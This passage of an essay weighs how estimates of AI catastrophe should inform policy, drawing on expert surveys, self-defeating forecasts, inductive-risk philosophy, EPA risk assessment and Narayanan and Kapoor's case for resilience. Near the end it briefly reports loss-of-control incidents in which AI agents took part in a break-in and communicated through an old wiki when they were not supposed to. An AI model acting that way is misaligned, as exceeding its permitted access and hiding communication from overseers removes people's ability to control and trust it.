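A few surveys have addressed policy directly. In March 2026 the physicist Greg Kestin surveyed the audience at a Harvard event where Soares argued that superintelligence would kill everyone. The question about extinction or permanent loss of human power included the assumption that AI companies would "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a median of 50% before the talk and 70% after it, among the 89 people who answered both times. AI researchers who answered nearly the same question in 2023, without the assumption about companies, gave a median of 5%.

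Kestin and Soares acknowledge that their extra clause may have pushed the answers up. It's unclear how much of the gap the clause explains, because the audience had also chosen to attend a talk about extinction, and AI had advanced a great deal since 2023. To measure the clause's effect, someone would have to split one group at random and include the clause in the question for only one half.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 specialists in three rounds, letting them see each other's reasoning and revise their answers. For each of 24 risks, experts with relevant knowledge estimated the chance of a catastrophe by late 2030, first under business as usual and then if governments and organisations made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in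 damage, which is far short of extinction.

The average estimate fell from 21.5% to 12% for AI with dangerous capabilities, and from 16.6% to 7% for competition between developers. Turning either pair into a forecast also requires the probability that people make the effort. If that probability is 50%, the forecast for dangerous capabilities is about 17%, and if it is 10%, the forecast is about 21%. The main weakness is that the researchers described the efforts only briefly, and they admit that different experts may have imagined different policies. One expert might have assumed a binding treaty, and another might have assumed better testing by companies.

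In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 biologists and biosecurity experts estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing over 100,000 in 2028. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Even with that capability, it fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against misuse and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The experts expected these measures to remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. Because the question specified the measures, someone who doubts that legislators will require screening can replace that assumption and keep the rest.

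When a survey question specifies only how the technology develops, the answers still depend on unstated assumptions about policy. In the institute's 2026 survey, the median expert put the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. Some of those experts expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws first, and others didn't, so two experts who agreed about how dangerous rapid progress is could still have given different numbers.

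### Forecasts that defeat themselves

An overall forecast can also change the thing it predicts. In the 1990s many computer programs stored years as two digits, so they might have read 2000 as 1900. Staff preparing Heathrow Airport for the date change told a consultant that they would have to close the airport if the lifts failed. Estimates of worldwide spending on preparation range from about $300 billion to $500 billion, according to Slate. Very little went wrong on the day, and many people concluded that the danger had never been real.

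The lack of disasters doesn't show who was right, because both successful repairs and a false alarm would have produced it. There is some evidence for each. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem judged in *Y2K Aftermath* that the threat was "very real" and the spending necessary. It also noted that the chips built into other equipment had failed less often than experts predicted. In Ord's terms, the repairs reduced the risk causally and the findings about chips reduced it evidentially. Slate adds that the committee avoided inquiring deeply into whether people had spent the money well, and that no other body had looked into it since.

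An estimate of Y2K failures that assumed no repairs would have been easier to check, because engineers could test an unrepaired machine whatever happened to the others. According to a British government report, research in 1997 found that about 5% of embedded systems failed such tests, as did between 50% and 80% of the more sophisticated ones. Later repairs did not affect those results, but they made the forecast of widespread failure wrong.

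A forecaster can sometimes find an overall forecast that stays accurate after people read it. Suppose, as before, that the risk is 4% with the policy and 20% without it, and that governments' chance of adopting the policy is five times the risk the forecaster announces. If the forecaster announces 20%, governments are certain to adopt the policy, and the true risk falls to 4%. Announcing 4% gives the policy only a 20% chance of adoption, which makes the true risk 16.8%. The only accurate forecast is about 11.1%, because announcing it gives the policy a 55.6% chance of adoption and makes the true risk 11.1%.

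If governments respond more abruptly, there may be no forecast that stays correct once announced. Suppose the risk is 20% if they do nothing and 4% if they act, and they act only when the announced risk is above 10%. Every announcement is then wrong, because any figure above 10% lowers the risk to 4% and any other figure leaves it at 20%. The post *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* compares this to shooting at a target that moves whenever one fires, and recommends making more conditional predictions.

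Forecasters may also be too gloomy because they forget that people react. Schubert (2016), in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, thinks we often underestimate how hard people will work to avoid a disaster once they see it coming. He suspects that many people confuse warnings about what will happen if nobody acts with predictions of what will happen. Such a warning can be correct even if it would be far too pessimistic as a prediction. Schubert doesn't claim that people always act in time, and at Edenville Dam they failed to do so despite 42 years of warning.

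### Why climate modellers publish separate scenarios

Climate modellers face the same problem, since future warming depends heavily on laws that governments have not yet passed. They mostly publish several conditional estimates. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate research, gave a best estimate of 3.6°C of warming by the end of the century on a pathway with no new climate policy, and 1.8°C on one with deep cuts in emissions. It did not assign a probability to either pathway.

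One reason to model climate policies separately, rather than make a single forecast, is that the main readers are governments deciding what to do. A minister who wants to know what a carbon tax would achieve needs to compare a world with the tax to one without it. A single forecast would partly reflect the modellers' guess about what the minister will decide. It would also change after every important election, even if scientists had learned nothing new about the climate. Climate scientists also have no special skill at predicting what parliaments will do.

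The drawback of publishing scenarios without probabilities is that readers supply their own. In 2020 the climate scientists Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters complained that researchers and journalists kept presenting a very high-emissions scenario as "business as usual", although it had become increasingly implausible. A scenario without a probability can frighten people much as a forecast does, which is a good argument for eventually saying how likely each scenario is.

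### Conditional estimates first, then the forecast

Defenders of the separation view can accept the arithmetic and still object to publishing only the result. Yudkowsky and Soares's website calls it "defeatist" to give a single probability of doom, and recommends one for each response society could choose. It distinguishes people who think the world can't prevent a catastrophe from people who think it can but won't.

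Readers cannot see that difference in a single number. Two forecasters might both put the risk at 18% for different reasons. The first thinks a treaty would not change the risk. The second thinks a treaty would cut the risk from 20% to 4% but has only a one-in-eight chance of happening. Only the second has a reason to support the treaty. If the public hears 18% from both and assumes that nothing can be done, support for the treaty may fall, and the second forecaster's pessimism about politics may prove correct. The website warns of this kind of self-fulfilling prophecy.

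Under the separation view, forecasters would therefore publish the two conditional estimates first, then the probability of the policy, and then the overall forecast that follows from them. Supporters of the forecasting view would lose very little, because people who can't influence the policy, such as a hospital planner deciding how much protective equipment to store, would still get the overall forecast they need. A legislator could use the conditional estimates instead. Anyone who thinks the forecaster is naive about politics could change the probability of the policy and recalculate.

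Predicting policy also makes part of the forecast testable. By 2035 we will know whether the United States has adopted the rules that Barnett predicted, and forecasters who were badly wrong can adjust. Nobody can check an extinction forecast in the same way, because nobody would be alive after an extinction to do it.

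## The view that risk analysis should be shaped by the decision it serves

Conditional estimates are useful only if their conditions match a choice that somebody faces. A legislator about to vote on safety testing gains little from knowing the risk with and without a worldwide treaty. Supporters of the decision-centred view therefore want the choice at hand to guide which questions analysts ask and how much evidence they require. Some philosophers defend the view as a claim about when anyone may accept a hypothesis, and advisers to American regulators have proposed a practical version for studying toxic chemicals.

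### How sure is sure enough

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists can't do their job without making ethical judgements. Their job includes accepting and rejecting hypotheses, and evidence never proves a hypothesis completely. A scientist who accepts one has therefore decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's physicists had needed to be that exploding the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

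Most philosophers already agreed that values influence which problems scientists study, but they could reply that those choices come before the science begins. Rudner's argument was harder to dismiss because it put the value judgement in the step where a scientist accepts a result. Philosophers call the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one *inductive risk*. Even in routine statistics, researchers who test at the usual 5% level will report an effect in about one of every twenty tests where none exists. Someone checking a drug for poison might reasonably accept more false alarms to miss fewer poisons.

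### The action threshold

The same reasoning gives a rule for when to act on a danger that may not be real. Acting on an unreal danger is a false alarm, and failing to act on a real one is a missed danger. The cost of each is how much worse the result is than if people had chosen correctly. If P is the probability that the danger is real, acting is better on average when:

P × cost of a missed danger > (1 − P) × cost of a false alarm

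Rearranging this gives the threshold:

P > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed danger)

If a missed danger does 19 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is 1/20, or 5%. Someone who puts the danger at 8% should therefore act, despite being 92% confident that there is no danger. If the two mistakes were equally harmful, the threshold would be 50%.

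The rule is a special case of one that Richard Jeffrey gave in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) for choosing between two acts. It assumes that people can measure both losses on one scale and care only about the average result. The statistician Abraham Wald had proposed a more cautious rule, which is to choose the act whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Jeffrey thought this too pessimistic for general use, because it treats nature as an opponent trying to do as much harm as possible. He granted that extreme caution is sometimes wise, but said nobody had worked out when.

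### Jeffrey's reply to Rudner

Jeffrey agreed that accepting a hypothesis involves values, and concluded that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. Suppose a scientist has tested a sample from a batch of polio vaccine and found no active virus. A doctor wants to give the vaccine to a child, and a vet wants to give it to a pet monkey. The evidence might be good enough for the monkey but not for the child. In that case, accepting the batch for everyone would expose the child to too much risk, and rejecting it would deny the monkey a vaccine that was safe enough. Jeffrey's solution is for the scientist to give both of them the probability that the batch is free of active virus, and let each decide whether it is high enough. This also supports the separation view, since a senator and an AI company can apply different thresholds to the same risk estimate.

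Rudner had already answered this proposal by arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 8% has accepted the hypothesis that it is 8%, and so must have judged the evidence for that figure strong enough. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than other hypotheses. But he called Rudner's objection one of the strongest against his own view, and he admitted that the difficulties with his view might be fatal. One of them is that physics textbooks present Maxwell's equations as laws, without giving their probability.

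Jeffrey has the better argument about belief. People can be 8% confident of something without first deciding to accept "8%" as a fact. But scientists who advise governments also have to report their beliefs. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Katie Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but defends his conclusion for such advisers, partly because of the format in which they must report their results. For example, an official form might offer only the boxes "below 5%" and "5% or more" when the evidence supports anything from 3% to 8%. To choose a box, the adviser has to consider which mistake would be worse. Writing "3% to 8%" would avoid most of the problem, though choosing the two ends of the range also takes some judgement.

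### Values inside the estimate

*Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, by the philosopher Heather Douglas, extends Rudner's point to earlier stages of research. Scientists also choose methods and decide how to classify ambiguous evidence, and mistakes there can hurt people too. Douglas thinks scientists should consider the consequences of such mistakes, as we expect everyone else to do. Emergency rooms, for instance, accept many false alarms to avoid sending home a patient who is having a heart attack. Criminal courts do the opposite, letting some guilty people go to avoid convicting more innocent ones.

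Cancer research shows how much these choices can change an estimate. In 1983 a committee of the US National Research Council published *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, usually known as the Red Book. Its first chapter, *The Nature of Risk Assessment*, explains that researchers give laboratory animals far larger doses of a chemical than people usually encounter, then use a mathematical model to estimate the effect of small doses. For one cancer-causing nitrosamine, the estimated dose that would give one rat in a million cancer was 0.03, 0.04 or 2.7 parts per billion, depending on the model, a 90-fold range. Experiments can't easily settle which model is right, because the effects at low doses are rare. Even a study of 24,000 animals was designed only to find the dose that causes a 1% increase in tumours.

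If the evidence doesn't favour any of the models, a cautious agency might use the one that makes the chemical look most dangerous. The consequences of error would then influence the estimate as well as the threshold, which is a difficulty for the separation view. Its defenders can reply that the agency should publish all three figures, but an assessment involves too many such choices to publish a figure for every combination. The committee counted 25 in deciding whether a chemical causes cancer and another 13 in relating the dose to the risk. Even two options for each would give about 275 billion combinations, so somebody has to choose which assumptions to use.

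The committee wanted agencies to agree on standard assumptions in advance and depart from them only for scientific reasons. Otherwise, it warned, assessors could pick cautious assumptions for chemicals their agency wanted to regulate and lenient ones for chemicals it wanted to leave alone. An agency can reasonably prefer to overestimate cancer risks in general, because underestimating them leads to deaths. But if it uses a lenient model for one solvent because factories can't do without it, the lower estimate is not evidence that the solvent is less likely to cause cancer.

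AI risk estimates have similar gaps. For example, an analyst has to decide how much an AI model's behaviour in a test reveals about a more capable successor. Someone worried about catastrophe could defend a cautious assumption if they stated it and applied it to every AI model. Switching to a lenient assumption because a treaty looked hopeless would be like using the lenient model for the solvent.

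### Whether political feasibility can move the threshold

Rudner's argument allows the stakes to affect how much evidence people demand. It does not justify giving a danger little weight because no policy is achievable. To see what feasibility changes, suppose that a catastrophe would cause a loss of 20, and a policy that would certainly prevent it would cause a loss of 1. Missing the danger then means a net loss of 19, because people suffer the catastrophe but avoid the loss from the policy. The threshold is 5%, as before.

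Technical feasibility does change this threshold. If the policy had a 50% chance of preventing the catastrophe, it would be worth adopting only if the probability of catastrophe were above 10%. If it had a 25% chance, the threshold would be 20%. A policy with less than a 5% chance of working would not be worth adopting even if the catastrophe were otherwise certain.

Political feasibility matters to people who are deciding whether to try to get the policy adopted. Suppose a campaign costs 0.1 whether or not it succeeds, and the policy would certainly work if adopted. The campaign is worthwhile when:

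chance of success × (20 × P − 1) > 0.1

| Chance that the campaign succeeds | Campaign only if the danger is above |
|---|---|
| 50% | 6% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 1% | 55% |

Someone who puts the danger at 8% should campaign if the chance of success is 50% but not if it is 10%, even though their estimate of the danger is the same in both cases. A legislature that already has the votes can ignore the table, because its threshold is still 5%. If campaigning required no resources, the campaigner's threshold would also be 5%, however unlikely success was.

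As with the tractability score, poor political prospects can make a campaign a lower priority without changing the risk estimate. Other decisions still depend on that estimate. A government that can't get a treaty might still pay for emergency planning, but if it had lowered its estimate when the treaty failed, it might wrongly decide that planning wasn't worth the money.

Someone could object that there seems to be no point in accepting a danger if nothing can be done about it, since accepting it in Rudner's sense means little more than treating it as real when deciding what to do. Even so, declining to accept that AI is dangerous isn't the same as accepting that it is safe, just as a chemist who can't confirm that a drug is free of poison hasn't shown that it contains any. "AI is safe" is also a hypothesis, and accepting it by mistake could be very harmful, since companies might drop precautions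 that don't depend on any treaty. By Rudner's own reasoning, accepting it would take strong evidence, and the failure of a treaty isn't evidence that AI is safe.

### Starting from the options

The Red Book separated risk assessment from risk management. Assessment uses the available facts to describe a hazard's effects on health. Management weighs possible policies, taking into account costs, engineering and politics. The committee wanted agencies to keep the two conceptually distinct, but it rejected proposals to move assessment into a separate organisation. It thought that assessors and managers should talk to each other and that a separate body would be slower to produce the reports agencies needed. Ten years later Warner North, who had served on the committee, was still arguing for this contact, and the National Research Council recorded his view that agencies had arguably gone too far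 in keeping the two activities apart.

In *Science and Decisions* (2009), a later National Research Council committee agreed that this had become a problem and advised the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to change the order of its questions. Traditionally, the agency started with a sign of possible harm, such as a disease cluster, and asked how likely and how serious the harm was. The committee wanted it to ask first what could reduce the harm, and then design an assessment to compare those options, usually including doing nothing.

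One reason was that some major assessments took more than ten years, according to the National Academies' summary of the report. The EPA had been working since the 1980s on trichloroethylene, a chemical linked to cancer, and did not expect to finish until 2010. Assessments of formaldehyde and dioxin had taken about as long. The committee thought assessors didn't know when to stop if they didn't know what decision they were informing. If the same filter is best under every plausible estimate of a chemical's danger, spending more years refining the estimate won't change which filter to buy.

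The committee also worried about averages that hide disagreement between models. Suppose one model of a danger gives 8%, another gives zero, and both seem equally likely to be right. The average is 4%, which is below the 5% threshold from before, so nobody should act yet. But a study that could reveal which model was right would have a 50% chance of showing that the danger was 8% and that action was worthwhile. With the costs used above, the study would be worth paying up to 0.3 for, nearly a third of the price of the policy. An analyst who reported only the 4% average would leave out the disagreement between the models, which is the best reason for doing more research.

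A decision-centred analyst might estimate AI risk under each law a legislature is considering. The Forecasting Research Institute came close to this when it surveyed biosecurity experts about specific safeguards on AI models and DNA orders. Feasibility can properly influence which estimates analysts produce first, because their time is limited and a vote may be only weeks away, but it should not affect the estimates themselves.

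### When the list of options is too short

The main danger of starting from the options is that someone may leave out the best one. The committee acknowledged that people with more power would find it easier to get their proposals considered, and that officials could manipulate an assessment by restricting its options. It replied that officials could already do this by asking assessors to examine only one chosen policy, and it thought an open process for collecting options would make this harder. Anyone affected could suggest an option, and the EPA would have to respond to every suggestion in writing, either by assessing it or by explaining why another option was clearly better.

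Edenville Dam shows both the promise and the limits of this approach. If the regulator and the owners had begun by listing every way to make the dam safer, instead of arguing about the spillway, someone might have suggested strengthening the embankment. But nobody had recognised that the embankment's slope was weak, so an assessment built around the known options could easily have compared several spillways and still missed the slope. Analysts still need to look for dangers that no proposed remedy addresses. The committee seems to have accepted this, since it wanted assessors to consider both problems and interventions, and it allowed quick initial studies whose only purpose was to find problems.

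It also said that when the law permits only a few options, assessors could assess those and also work out whether the restrictions ruled out a better policy. The same approach would suit policies that are legal but politically unlikely. Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 20% with no new rules, 15% with mandatory testing and 4% with a pause. Officials who think a pause is impossible may ask only about testing. If the analyst includes the pause anyway, the officials learn that the risk with testing is 11 percentage points higher than with a pause. They might still choose testing, but they would know how much they could gain by checking whether a pause was really impossible.

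### Keeping preferences out of the answers

Some people feared that if assessors knew which policies their managers were considering, the managers would find it easier to influence the results. The committee replied that keeping assessors ignorant offers little protection, because a manager can order them to make a risk look smaller without telling them why. It still thought that closer contact required stronger safeguards, and it proposed four:

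- The agency should define the separate responsibilities of assessors and managers, and evaluate staff on whether they fulfil them.
- It should make its assumptions and judgements more widely available.
- It should document the rules it followed and the information it had at each important stage.
- Every year, it should submit some of its decisions to independent reviewers, who would publish their findings.

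These safeguards would make interference easier to detect, but they wouldn't stop an assessor from guessing what the managers wanted and leaning that way without realising it. Standard assumptions, which both committees supported, protect better against this because the agency chooses them before anyone knows which policy they will favour. AI forecasters have few such agreed assumptions, but they could get some of the same benefit by publishing how they plan to make an estimate before they know which bills a legislature will consider.

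The committee had fairly little evidence that starting from the options would speed up the EPA's work. It relied mostly on argument and three simplified examples, and it recommended trying the approach in demonstration projects first. It took seriously the objection that comparing more options could cause more delay, but replied that once assessors have built a good model for one option, adding others should take relatively little time. That seems plausible for emission limits on a single chemical, but less so for AI policies, where a treaty and a testing law might need quite different models.

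### A low bar for very large dangers

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) applies this kind of reasoning to AI. He argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. The threshold formula gives the same result, because the probability at which people should act falls as the harm from a missed danger rises. Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thinks people would neglect the principle less often if it had a slogan as familiar as "correlation is not causation", and he suggests "big bang, low bar".

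Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The day before, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the booster rockets, had warned that cold weather could make the rockets' rubber seals fail. A NASA manager asked whether they wanted him to wait until April, but the inconvenience of a delay was no evidence that the seals would hold. NASA's management said it aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about 1 in 100. The manager's question doesn't prove that the launch schedule had influenced management's figure, but Price treats disdain for experts who bring unwelcome news as a warning sign.

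For AI, Price suggests a much stricter standard than the shuttle's. Airlines operate about 100,000 flights a day, so three serious accidents a year would be roughly one for every 10 million flights. He offers this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from an AI that could threaten the whole species.

Price uses the principle to criticise a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI was already causing harm. He objects that the editors dismissed leading researchers without the expertise or certainty this would require, though he doesn't claim to know that the doomsday warnings are right. He places a heavier burden of proof on those who want to set the concern aside, because wrongly ignoring a threat to humanity would be far worse than wrongly investigating one. He also rejects the choice between present and future harms, since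 governments can study both, and today's decisions about AI may limit what people can do later.

One objection to Price is that nobody can calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe from past cases. He replies that the *Challenger* engineers had no large trials to rely on either, and that people who have to choose must often work with rough expert judgements. Another objection, known as Pascal's mugging, is that if a large enough disaster justifies action at any probability, a stranger could get whatever they wanted by threatening something terrible enough. Price accepts that this worry is reasonable in general but thinks it has little to do with AI, because the probabilities researchers give are far from tiny. Hubinger's recent figure, for example, is more than one in ten.

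A danger can be likely enough to take seriously without being likely enough to justify every policy against it. Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost 1,000,000. A research programme that costs 1 and has a one-in-ten chance of preventing the catastrophe is worth funding if the danger is above 1 in 100,000. A ban that costs 50,000 and would certainly prevent it is worthwhile only if the danger is above 5%. The slogan covers how bad the disaster would be but not the harm from a false alarm, which could be very large if a long ban delayed new medicines. Nearly everyone in the dispute would put the danger above the first threshold, so Price has a strong case against refusing to discuss it. Many of them disagree about whether it is above the second, and his principle can't settle that.

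## The view that policy should not wait for, or rest on, estimates of AI catastrophe

If a ban on advanced AI is worthwhile only above a certain level of danger, someone has to judge whether the danger exceeds that level. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think nobody can judge this well enough to justify a law. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that governments should choose policies that fit a wide range of risk estimates and would do more good than harm even if the risk were negligible.

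*Ten Principles for AI Policy*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, also asks policymakers to suspend judgement about which AI forecast is right. RAND's *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (2026) notes that leading experts disagree about the speed and risks of AI, and recommends preparing society to withstand many kinds of shocks.

### Why they distrust the numbers

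A forecaster who wants to convince a sceptic can appeal to past cases, a theory or personal judgement. Car insurers use past cases, estimating a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers. Two insurers might choose different comparison groups, but their estimates might differ by only about 20%. For AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. They grant that no event has a perfect comparison group, but think human extinction caused by AI is much further from past experience than, say, a country leaving the euro.

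A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but scientists have recorded thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from them. They can also use data from nuclear tests to work out how large an impact must be to raise enough dust to ruin farming worldwide. There is no comparable theory of AI. Some researchers estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it must match the human brain. That assumption is far shakier than those behind the asteroid estimates, and it has no bearing on whether people would lose control of AI.

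That leaves personal judgement, and even well-informed people's judgements differ enormously. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with training and practice in forecasting, spent months trying to persuade each other. The median estimate of AI causing extinction by 2100 was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more. A quarter of the superforecasters gave estimates too close to zero to see on the published graph. Few people changed their minds, despite cash incentives for persuading others.

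Forecasters' track records don't show that their estimates of AI catastrophe are reliable either, because predicting elections well doesn't demonstrate skill at predicting a completely different kind of event. Narayanan and Kapoor add a thought experiment about rare events. One forecaster always knows the true probability. Another is just as good, except that she never gives a figure below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, under a common scoring rule called the logarithmic score, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first forecaster is better.

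That calculation assumes that the two forecasters predict different events, most of which are not rare. If both predicted the same thousand or so events, all with true chances below 1%, the first would usually get the better logarithmic score. Habitual exaggeration of small risks is therefore easier to detect than the essay suggests. The lack of comparable events is a more serious problem, because someone could judge a thousand unlikely political events perfectly and still know nothing about superintelligence.

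Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published estimates are too high, partly because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to study it. They set aside possible reasons why the estimates might be too low, arguing that campaigners are using high estimates, not low ones, to justify limits on freedom. This argument is about who has to prove their case and, like doubts about campaigners' motives, doesn't show that the risk is low.

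Even a sound estimate can mislead the people who use it. When Lina Khan led the Federal Trade Commission, she bewildered experts by calling herself an optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears.

*A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, replies that numerical forecasts make people accountable, because others can check who has predicted AI progress well. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for forecasts of AI's abilities or economic effects. They don't mind companies using extinction forecasts in private decisions, but they object to governments using them to justify public policy.

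A reader of their 2024 essay raised a different problem, which also affects the conditional estimates that the separation view recommends. It is hard to say what AI development without any safety work would look like, because AI companies try to make their products controllable anyway to satisfy customers. An asteroid approaching while nobody tries to stop it is easy to imagine by comparison. A forecaster can partly avoid this problem by assuming no new laws but including the safety work companies would do voluntarily.

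### What a government owes the people it restricts

Governments often act on rough guesses, so unreliable numbers alone wouldn't rule out strict AI laws. Narayanan and Kapoor add a principle of liberal democracy, that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that stopped companies from releasing open models, which anyone can download and run, would owe an explanation to everyone who benefits from them. A forecaster's hunch that the risk is 10% would not be a good explanation. Paying for better defences against AI would need less justification, because it restricts people less.

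The principle is harder to apply than it looks, because reasonable people who fear AI haven't agreed to run the risk that companies are imposing on them. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027* about the rapid arrival of superintelligence, raises another objection in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It challenges Narayanan and Kapoor, who worry about AI entrenching discrimination, to show that acting on that worry wouldn't limit anyone's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs.

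### Why they doubt that restrictions would hold

Narayanan and Kapoor explain their doubts about enforcement in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to get, yet limiting their spread has still taken a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. They argue that AI has no equivalent bottleneck, because the main techniques are well known and open models are only months behind the best closed ones.

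They conclude that restricting access would delay the spread of dangerous abilities by a few months at most. A government that wanted a longer delay would need to license AI models and restrict open ones, and might end up controlling what researchers can publish. The United States once tried to control encryption software in a similar way, by restricting exports and opening a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually reversed these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking.

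Narayanan and Kapoor don't oppose every restriction. They describe limits on chip exports as modest, and think testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. They call an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it targets harms nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They want a stronger justification the more of these features an intervention has. Miotti and Kokotajlo would dispute the comparison with uranium, since both think advanced chips and large data centres are a bottleneck that governments could control.

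### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor instead recommend resilience, which they define as a system's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. When the internet allowed malicious software to spread between computers, software companies paid people to report weaknesses, tested their programs automatically and got better at distributing fixes. Governments didn't restrict access to computers. Programs that find security flaws far faster than any person have been freely available for years, and defenders now rely on them. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the transition was painful, and that for a time teenagers could take down major websites.

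Narayanan and Kapoor want hospitals, schools and power grids to get similar help against AI-assisted attacks. For biological attacks, they propose better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and closer tracking of dangerous materials. An attacker with perfect instructions from an AI model would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, each of which is a chance to stop the attack. These measures would also work against an attacker who had never used AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor think the measures are worthwhile at almost any estimate of AI risk.

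Resilience can work alongside limits on AI itself. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) calls adaptation a crucial complement to measures that change what AI systems can do. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also favour a broad set of defences, including aligning AI, but want resilience, the most neglected at present, to become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want society's safety to depend on keeping them scarce.

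The main difficulty with resilience is political, because Congress would have to pass laws and provide money, and many agencies would have to cooperate. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the US government is not known for doing this well, and that it is much easier for presidents to act alone to restrict AI companies. They still recommend resilience, because they think that it would work better and that governments need to improve at ordinary policymaking.

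### Where feasibility enters their argument

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore judge policies largely by their technical feasibility. They reject restrictions on access mainly because they think these would fail or do too much damage, and they support resilience despite its poor political prospects. They don't argue that because nobody can restrict AI, it must be safe.

Narayanan and Kapoor have other reasons for thinking the danger is relatively low. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, and that the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that AI does harm when people deploy it, which gives society many opportunities to intervene. They also think that people can control AI systems without aligning them, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly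 hard". Any of these claims could be wrong, but none of them depends on whether a government can enforce a ban.

If anything, they expect more harm under some policies because enforcement is difficult. They warn that a country relying on restrictions could be caught unprepared if a technical breakthrough made powerful models cheap to train. This estimate is conditional on the world having chosen restrictions over resilience.

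Narayanan and Kapoor say that their slogan, "AI is normal technology", is a description of current AI, a prediction about its future and a recommendation about how to treat it, so a reader who likes the recommendation might accept the prediction without separate evidence. They have a reason for combining the prediction and the recommendation, since they think people's choices will help determine whether AI stays under control. But someone could support everything they say about resilience and still think superintelligence is likely to arrive soon.

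Evidence about the danger still matters to Kapoor and Narayanan. In 2025 they acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI learned to improve itself. A year later, the research agenda they published with Bommasani included measuring progress towards self-improvement. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) also discusses recent failures of control in more than 13,000 words. Its cases include the Hugging Face break-in, which involved hundreds of OpenAI's agents, and agents that communicated through an old wiki when they weren't supposed to.

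### Acting before the evidence is in

The reader who complains that "uncertainty cuts both ways" is right that there is a tension in the 2024 essay. Narayanan and Kapoor say that nobody can estimate the risk reliably, but also that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. If the uncertainty is as deep as they say, they can't be very confident in the second claim. The reader accepts policies that would help if the risk were negligible, but asks whether they shouldn't also help if the risk is high.

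Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict people. Many lawyers would put less weight on that burden. In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Matthew Tokson, Yonathan Arbel and Albert Lin argue for regulating AI systems themselves as well as particular uses of them, despite uncertainty about the largest risks. Legislators seldom know exactly how dangerous a new technology is, and if they wait to find out, other people bear the risk in the meantime. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that governments should act now. They differ from Tokson and his coauthors over which actions uncertainty can justify, since screening DNA orders restricts people much less than controlling who may build an AI model.

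Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell make a related argument in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They value evidence, but warn that governments will systematically neglect some risks if they demand too much of it before regulating. The tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s both used calls for better evidence to delay regulation. Casper and his co-authors want the first AI laws to produce the missing evidence, for example by requiring companies to register their models and report serious incidents.

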